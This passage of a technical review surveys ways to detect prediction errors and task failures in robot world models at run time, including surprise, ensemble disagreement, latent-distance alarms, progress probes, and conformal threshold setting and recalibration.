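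In a variant of the theorem, the agent chooses nearly optimally according to its own world model, which may be wrong. Its bets then reveal that model instead of the true probabilities. This suggests a test for a planner that accepts such goals and has an explicit world model. Suppose the door really opens 70% of the time but the model predicts 50%. If the agent switches sides at about k = 50, it is probably acting on its model, and if it switches at about 70, its choices must draw on something else.

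## Monitoring a model while it runs

Most of the tests described so far compare a world model with something the researcher already knows, such as a ball's true position or the real outcome of an action. A robot at work has no such reference. A monitor has to compute its warnings from the model's internal numbers and from observations as they arrive. Four kinds of signal are in use:

| Signal | What it measures | Available in imagination | What it can miss |
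|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | How far a new observation moves the model from its forecast | No | Errors in plans the agent has not carried out |
| Ensemble disagreement | How far separately trained predictors differ | Yes | Errors that all the predictors share |
| Distance from familiar latents | How unusual a latent is compared with recorded ones | Yes | Wrong predictions that look ordinary |
| Trained probe | A quantity linked to failure, such as progress on the task | Depends on its input | Failures that leave that quantity unchanged |

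All four can use hooks that stay in place, as long as the hooks copy only the data the alarm uses. Full caching makes the model several times slower.

### Surprise

Surprise costs almost nothing in an RSSM, which computes the prior and the posterior anyway. Take a latent with one two-way variable, a prior of (0.5, 0.5) and a posterior of (0.9, 0.1):

D = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37 nats.

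Had the prior been (0.1, 0.9), a confident forecast of the wrong outcome, the same posterior would have given 1.76 nats.

The posterior requires a real observation, so surprise can't be computed during imagination. If a planner evaluates a movement that would knock a cup off the table, surprise can rise only after the robot starts the movement. High surprise also doesn't prove that the model is faulty, because even a perfect model of a coin toss can't predict each result.

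The usual alarm goes off when surprise exceeds a fixed threshold. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, replaced the threshold with a comparison inside DreamerV2. Write q(h, x) for the posterior given memory h and frame x, p(h) for the prior, and h₀ for an empty memory. The alarm goes off when

D( q(h, x) ‖ p(h) ) > D( q(h, x) ‖ p(h₀) ) − D( q(h, x) ‖ q(h₀, x) ).

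The left side is surprise. The right side measures how much the frame helps a model with no memory reach the same posterior. Suppose the posterior is (0.9, 0.1), the frame alone gives (0.85, 0.15), and an empty memory gives (0.5, 0.5). The right side is then about 0.36. If the prior is (0.8, 0.2), surprise is 0.04 and there is no alarm. If the prior is (0.2, 0.8), surprise is 1.15, which triggers an alarm.

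Zollicoffer and colleagues tested their rule on trained agents by changing the agents' environments, such as by making the cars in the Atari game Freeway invisible. They report that it outperformed earlier detectors. The rule has no threshold to set, which is convenient when nobody knows how large a change to expect, but a developer who gets too many false alarms can't raise a threshold to reduce them.

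### Disagreement and drifting rollouts

A monitor can measure ensemble disagreement before the agent acts. Predictors trained from different random starts tend to agree where they had plenty of data and differ where they had little. Disagreement is therefore a fairly good sign of scarce data in models that predict physical states directly, but Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found in *Biased Dreams* that it can fail during long rollouts in a recurrent state-space model (RSSM).

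They trained Dreamer-style agents on four simulated control tasks, with five random seeds per task, and gave each agent an ensemble of five networks that predict the next latent. The experiment then had four steps:

1. Collect rollouts of 50 steps from 1,000 random starting states for each trained agent.
2. Pick the ten states where the ensemble disagreed least and the ten where it disagreed most.
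3. Run ten new imagined rollouts of 50 steps from each of these states.
4. Carry out the same actions in the simulator and compare the body positions with those decoded from the imagined latents.

Each task had 500 rollouts for each kind of starting state. From familiar states, disagreement stayed low while the error in body position grew. From unfamiliar states, disagreement started high but soon fell to the level seen from familiar states, and the error still grew. The results were similar for Gaussian and categorical latents.

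Berger and colleagues attribute this to a pull towards parts of the latent space that the training data covers well. Suppose a simulated walker trips and falls, but in the model's rollout it recovers its stride. All five networks were trained on plenty of normal walking, so their predictions for the next imagined step agree even though the walker in the simulator is on the ground.

Predicted rewards were also systematically too high in these rollouts, but they were accurate when each one-step prediction started from a latent updated with a real observation. This may be because a trained agent spends most of its time doing well, so the familiar regions are also the rewarding ones. An actor trained on such rollouts could learn to rely on recoveries that never happen.

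The evidence for the pull is mainly a set of two-dimensional plots of the latent space, which Berger and colleagues treat as observations, not proof. Some of the fall in disagreement is also expected, because they chose the unfamiliar states because their scores were extreme. Neither point explains why the error grew when starting from familiar states while disagreement stayed low.

Vakalis measured how well disagreement among five separately trained PreJEPA models ranks their prediction errors on the Cheetah task. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 in situations typical of a trained policy, but 0.027, indistinguishable from zero, in situations produced by random actions. A follow-up varied the starting situation and the later actions separately, and the ranking got worse as either became less familiar.

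This is a problem for planners because they try many unusual actions. Disagreement might still be higher overall for random actions, which would indicate that the model is outside its usual range, but it could not identify the worst predictions for those actions. PreJEPA's predictions also moved towards the training data, as *Biased Dreams* would suggest, but they did not meet the full test for such a pull that Vakalis had set in advance.

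### Carrying doubt through a rollout

An alarm that considers each step separately loses track of an earlier doubtful step once the rollout returns to familiar ground. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* keeps a running product instead. Its transition network outputs an amount of evidence for each class of the latent. If S is the total evidence, the doubt at that step is

u = 2 / (2 + S).

Evidence of 198 gives a doubt u of 0.01, the lowest value allowed, and evidence of 2 gives 0.5. A training penalty lowers the evidence wherever experience does not support it. Trust in a rollout is the product of (1 − u)/0.99 over its steps. Ten steps with a doubt of 0.1 each leave a trust of about 0.39, and later steps cannot raise it.

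The doubt signal differs from entropy, which measures how spread out a prediction is. A network can make a sharp prediction even for a combination of state and action it has never encountered. In the paper's walking test, the doubt signal triggered an alarm before all 20 falls, while entropy triggered none. In a navigation test, abandoning low-trust plans cut the steps needed to reach the goal from 362 to 190.

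The results are promising, but the alarm's usefulness also depends on how often it goes off during normal walking. The method changes how the model trains, so it can't be added to a finished model. It may also miss errors that build up in familiar states, where the uncertainty at each step is low.

### Distance from familiar latents

A simple distance alarm measures how far a new latent is from the nearest recorded ones, or fits a Gaussian distribution to the recorded latents and checks how unlikely the new one is. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) uses a more flexible version. It trains a network to remove noise added to the latents that really followed a given state, then applies that network to a predicted latent. If the network makes a large correction, the prediction is unlike anything that normally follows that state.

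They tested this on DINO-WM, a world model that predicts image features, in two navigation tasks. They counted the half of its predictions with the larger errors as wrong. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network's AUROC was 0.80 on one task and 0.69 on the other, compared with 0.65 and 0.63 for a simple Gaussian.

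This alarm can miss a prediction that is plausible but wrong. If an agent turns left and the model predicts the corridor on the right, the predicted latent looks ordinary. Alrasheed and colleagues tried to detect such cases with a second network that checks whether the predicted change fits the action, but it scored 0.49. They explain that the world model receives the action as input, so even its wrong predictions usually fit the action. A distance alarm would probably also miss a rollout that drifts into familiar regions, for the same reason an ensemble does.

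Vakalis tried an equal-weight combination of distance and disagreement on PreJEPA, where it slightly improved the ranking of errors, then applied the same formula unchanged to two other kinds of model.

| Rank correlation with error | TD-MPC2 | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.776 | 0.417 |
| Disagreement and distance | 0.756 | 0.388 |
| Distance alone | 0.521 | 0.140 |

The gain on PreJEPA was 0.024 and the losses were 0.020 and 0.028. All three differences are small, but their confidence intervals exclude zero. The results cover only one formula on one task, so another correction might transfer better. Until someone shows that, disagreement alone is the safer default, and a distance correction needs testing on each new kind of model.

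### Three signals from a video world model

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, are more optimistic. By hallucination they mean a prediction that looks plausible but departs from reality, and they argue that it occurs mostly where training data is thin. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and computed three signals that need neither labels nor extra networks:

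- Round-trip residual: ‖ẑ − enc(dec(ẑ))‖, the change in a predicted latent ẑ after the model decodes it into a picture and encodes it again.
- Flow instability: how much the predicted frame still shifts in the later steps of removing noise.
- Seed variance: how much the prediction varies when generation starts from different random noise.

Busy scenes raise all three signals, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the scene's typical motion. On about 9,000 held-out clips, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.8 with rollout quality, measured as improvement over repeating the last frame. The table gives AUROC for detecting two kinds of failure.

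| Signal | Model ignores actions | Rollout no better than a frozen frame |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Seed variance | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Scene motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.814 | 0.731 |

Scene motion alone does about as well as the signals in the second column, which makes those results less impressive. A frozen frame is hard to beat when little moves, and dividing by motion raises the scores of those scenes. The signals do add something in the first column. But these AUROC values are aggregated by task, so they show that the signals can identify tasks the model handles badly, which is easier than identifying when a rollout goes wrong. The results are therefore compatible with those in *Biased Dreams*.

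Using the round-trip residual to collect data gives better evidence that it finds real gaps. On ten new tasks, Hansen and Wang had an agent seek out situations with a high residual, gathered 50 trajectories per task, and trained the model further on them. The model's planning score rose from 0.276 to 0.325. Training on random data gave 0.228, and training on data from experts or human players gave 0.362. Each score comes from only three episodes per task, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

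### Checking a plan before acting

Joint-embedding models have no prior or posterior, but a monitor can still compare the predicted latent with the encoding of the next real observation. Walker, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2026), in *Behavioral Monitoring of JEPA World Models with Jacobian Centroids*, make this comparison in LeWorldModel and add a second one, based on how the network responds to its input. For a layer g with input x, the Jacobian centroid has the entries

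cⱼ = Σᵢ ∂gᵢ/∂xⱼ,

so cⱼ measures how much the sum of the layer's outputs changes when input number j changes slightly. Two states can have similar activations but different centroids, in which case the layer would react differently to small changes in them.

Walker and colleagues tested LeWorldModel with goals 25 steps away, which it usually reached, and goals 75 steps away, which it reached only 18.8% of the time on Push-T and 34.8% on Two-Room. The table gives the AUROC for predicting failure. The goal code describes a state by a few learned features of its centroids and compares them with the goal's features.

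| Signal | Push-T, near | Two-Room, near | Push-T, far | Two-Room, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted and real latents | 0.876 | 0.756 | 0.910 | 0.817 |
| Their centroids | 0.863 | 0.910 | 0.914 | 0.913 |
| Goal code from centroids | 0.681 | 0.923 | 0.951 | 0.978 |
| Predicted distance to the goal | 0.782 | 0.971 | 0.947 | 0.945 |

Centroids clearly help on Two-Room when the monitor compares predictions with outcomes, but they make almost no difference on Push-T. The distance in the last row is an important baseline because the planner computes it anyway, and for distant goals it performs almost as well as the best centroid signal.

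The more useful result is an alarm that works before the first action. It flags the episode if the centroids from the planner's first plan differ too much from those for the goal. Walker and colleagues set the threshold using only nearby goals.

| | Push-T | Two-Room |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms with nearby goals | 0% | 1% |
| Distant-goal episodes flagged | 72 of 250 | 125 of 250 |
| Success rate of flagged episodes | 0% | 3.8% |
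| Share of all distant-goal failures flagged | about 35% | about 74% |

The last row follows from the others and the overall success rates. The monitor's alarms are nearly always right, but it misses almost two thirds of the failures on Push-T. When flagged episodes were given a closer goal, 26% succeeded on Push-T and 30% on Two-Room, although reaching a closer goal is not the original task. The only change tested was a more distant goal, so the monitor may not detect a new object or a slippery floor.

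### Progress probes

Developers can also train an alarm for a specific purpose. *Foresight* (2026) trains a network on a world model's latents to predict whether an episode will fail, so it needs examples of failure. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) needs only examples of success. Its system, π₀.₅, is a robot policy, not a world model, but the method could also work on a world model's latent state.

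A linear probe reads the policy's activations and predicts the fraction of the task that remains. If T is the length of a successful demonstration, the target at step t is 1 − t/T. During operation the alarm score is

s = (predicted fraction remaining) − (1 − t/μ),

where μ is the average length of a successful episode. Suppose μ is 100 steps. At step 60 the robot should have 0.4 of the task left. If the probe gives 0.7, the score is 0.3, and the alarm goes off if that exceeds the threshold.

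Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the probe on 600 simulated episodes, half of them failures. Its AUROC was 0.909 for separating failed episodes from successful ones and 0.788 for separating failed moments from normal ones. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the probe had detected 19% of failures by halfway through the episode, 54% by three quarters of the way through and 64% by the end. A small network whose training data also included failures detected 77% by the end but only 41% by the three-quarter point.

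The comparison lacks a baseline that uses only a timer. The score rises automatically as time passes, and failed episodes may run longer than successful ones, so an alarm that goes off whenever a task takes unusually long might also do well. Comparing its false-alarm and detection rates with the monitor's would show how much the activations add.

On a real robot arm, AUROC for individual moments ranged from 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy to 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, which is far worse than guessing. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilled beans barely change the activations. But the pouring score was 0.84 when the probe was trained without that task. With only 20 episodes per task, single-task scores are probably too noisy to interpret closely.

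### Setting a threshold

A false-alarm rate should refer to whole episodes. If an alarm goes off wrongly in 1% of time steps and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 steps is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Scores at neighbouring steps are usually similar, which lowers this figure, but it can still be far above 1%. Conformal prediction, a method for setting thresholds from held-out data, avoids the problem by using the highest score in each episode:

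1. Collect n successful episodes that played no part in training the model or the alarm.
2. Record the highest alarm score in each one.
3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α per episode.
4. Sort the n highest scores from low to high and use number k as the threshold, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 episodes and α = 0.05, so k = 20 × 0.95 = 19 and the threshold is the 19th-lowest score, which is the highest of the 19. If a new successful episode comes from the same conditions, each of the 20 episodes is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new one has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold. With fewer than 19 episodes, k would be larger than the number of episodes, and no threshold could guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

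The guarantee is an average over possible sets of calibration episodes, so a particular set may give a higher false-alarm rate. With 19 episodes, the chance that the true rate is above 10% is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. With 99 episodes and the 95th score as the threshold, that chance falls to about 2.5%. The guarantee also depends on correcting the threshold for a finite sample. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the simple (1 − α) quantile without this correction and accordingly treats its false-alarm rate as approximate. With 19 episodes, that quantile is usually close to the second-highest score, for which the rate is nearly 10%.

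A threshold can also vary over time, which helps when scores normally rise at some point, such as when a gripper touches an object. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) splits the successful episodes into two groups, using the first to find the typical score at each time step and the second to decide how far above that score to set the threshold. The guarantee still covers the whole episode.

The usefulness of an alarm also depends on how common failures are. If 10 of every 1,000 episodes failed, the progress probe, with its final figures of 64% detection and 5% false alarms, would detect about 6 of the failures and raise about 50 false alarms, so only about one alarm in nine would be real. In the evaluation, where half of the episodes were failures, about 93% of alarms were real. A developer with rare failures may therefore need a much lower α and enough calibration episodes to support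 it, which means at least 999 for α = 0.001.

Detection rates also depend on the counting rule. The surgical study counts a failure as detected only if the alarm exceeds its threshold at or after the moment human annotators marked as the start of the failure. Otherwise, an alarm that went off at random early in the episode would count as detecting a later failure.

### When to recalibrate

The guarantee holds only if new episodes resemble the calibration episodes, and in real deployments they often don't. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which uses a world model's uncertainty as a failure alarm for a two-armed robot, acknowledges that its data breaks this assumption. The calibration still worked in practice, but the paper warns that harmless changes, such as a new background colour, may cause false alarms.

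The threshold needs recalibrating after any change that can shift the scores, including further training of the world model or the policy, a new camera, gripper or task, and different image preprocessing. An agent that keeps learning needs regular recalibration because normal surprise falls as its predictions improve, and the old threshold becomes too high to detect moderate problems.

Counting false alarms can reveal an unnoticed change. If the true false-alarm rate is 5%, 100 successful episodes should produce about 5 false alarms. Ten or more would occur only about 3% of the time, so a count that high is a good reason to investigate. Too few alarms can also mean that the scores have shifted, but 100 episodes are hardly enough to show it, since even zero alarms has a probability of 0.6%.

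Recalibrating immediately can hide a real fault. Suppose someone moves a robot's camera and surprise doubles. Recalibrating on new episodes would raise the threshold and stop the alarms, even if the world model now gets object positions wrong. The developer should first compare some rollouts with real outcomes under the new conditions. If the robot plans with the model, the developer should also check the effects of actions with matched interventions. A new threshold is enough if the predictions are still accurate. Otherwise, the model needs more data from the new camera position before anyone resets the alarm.
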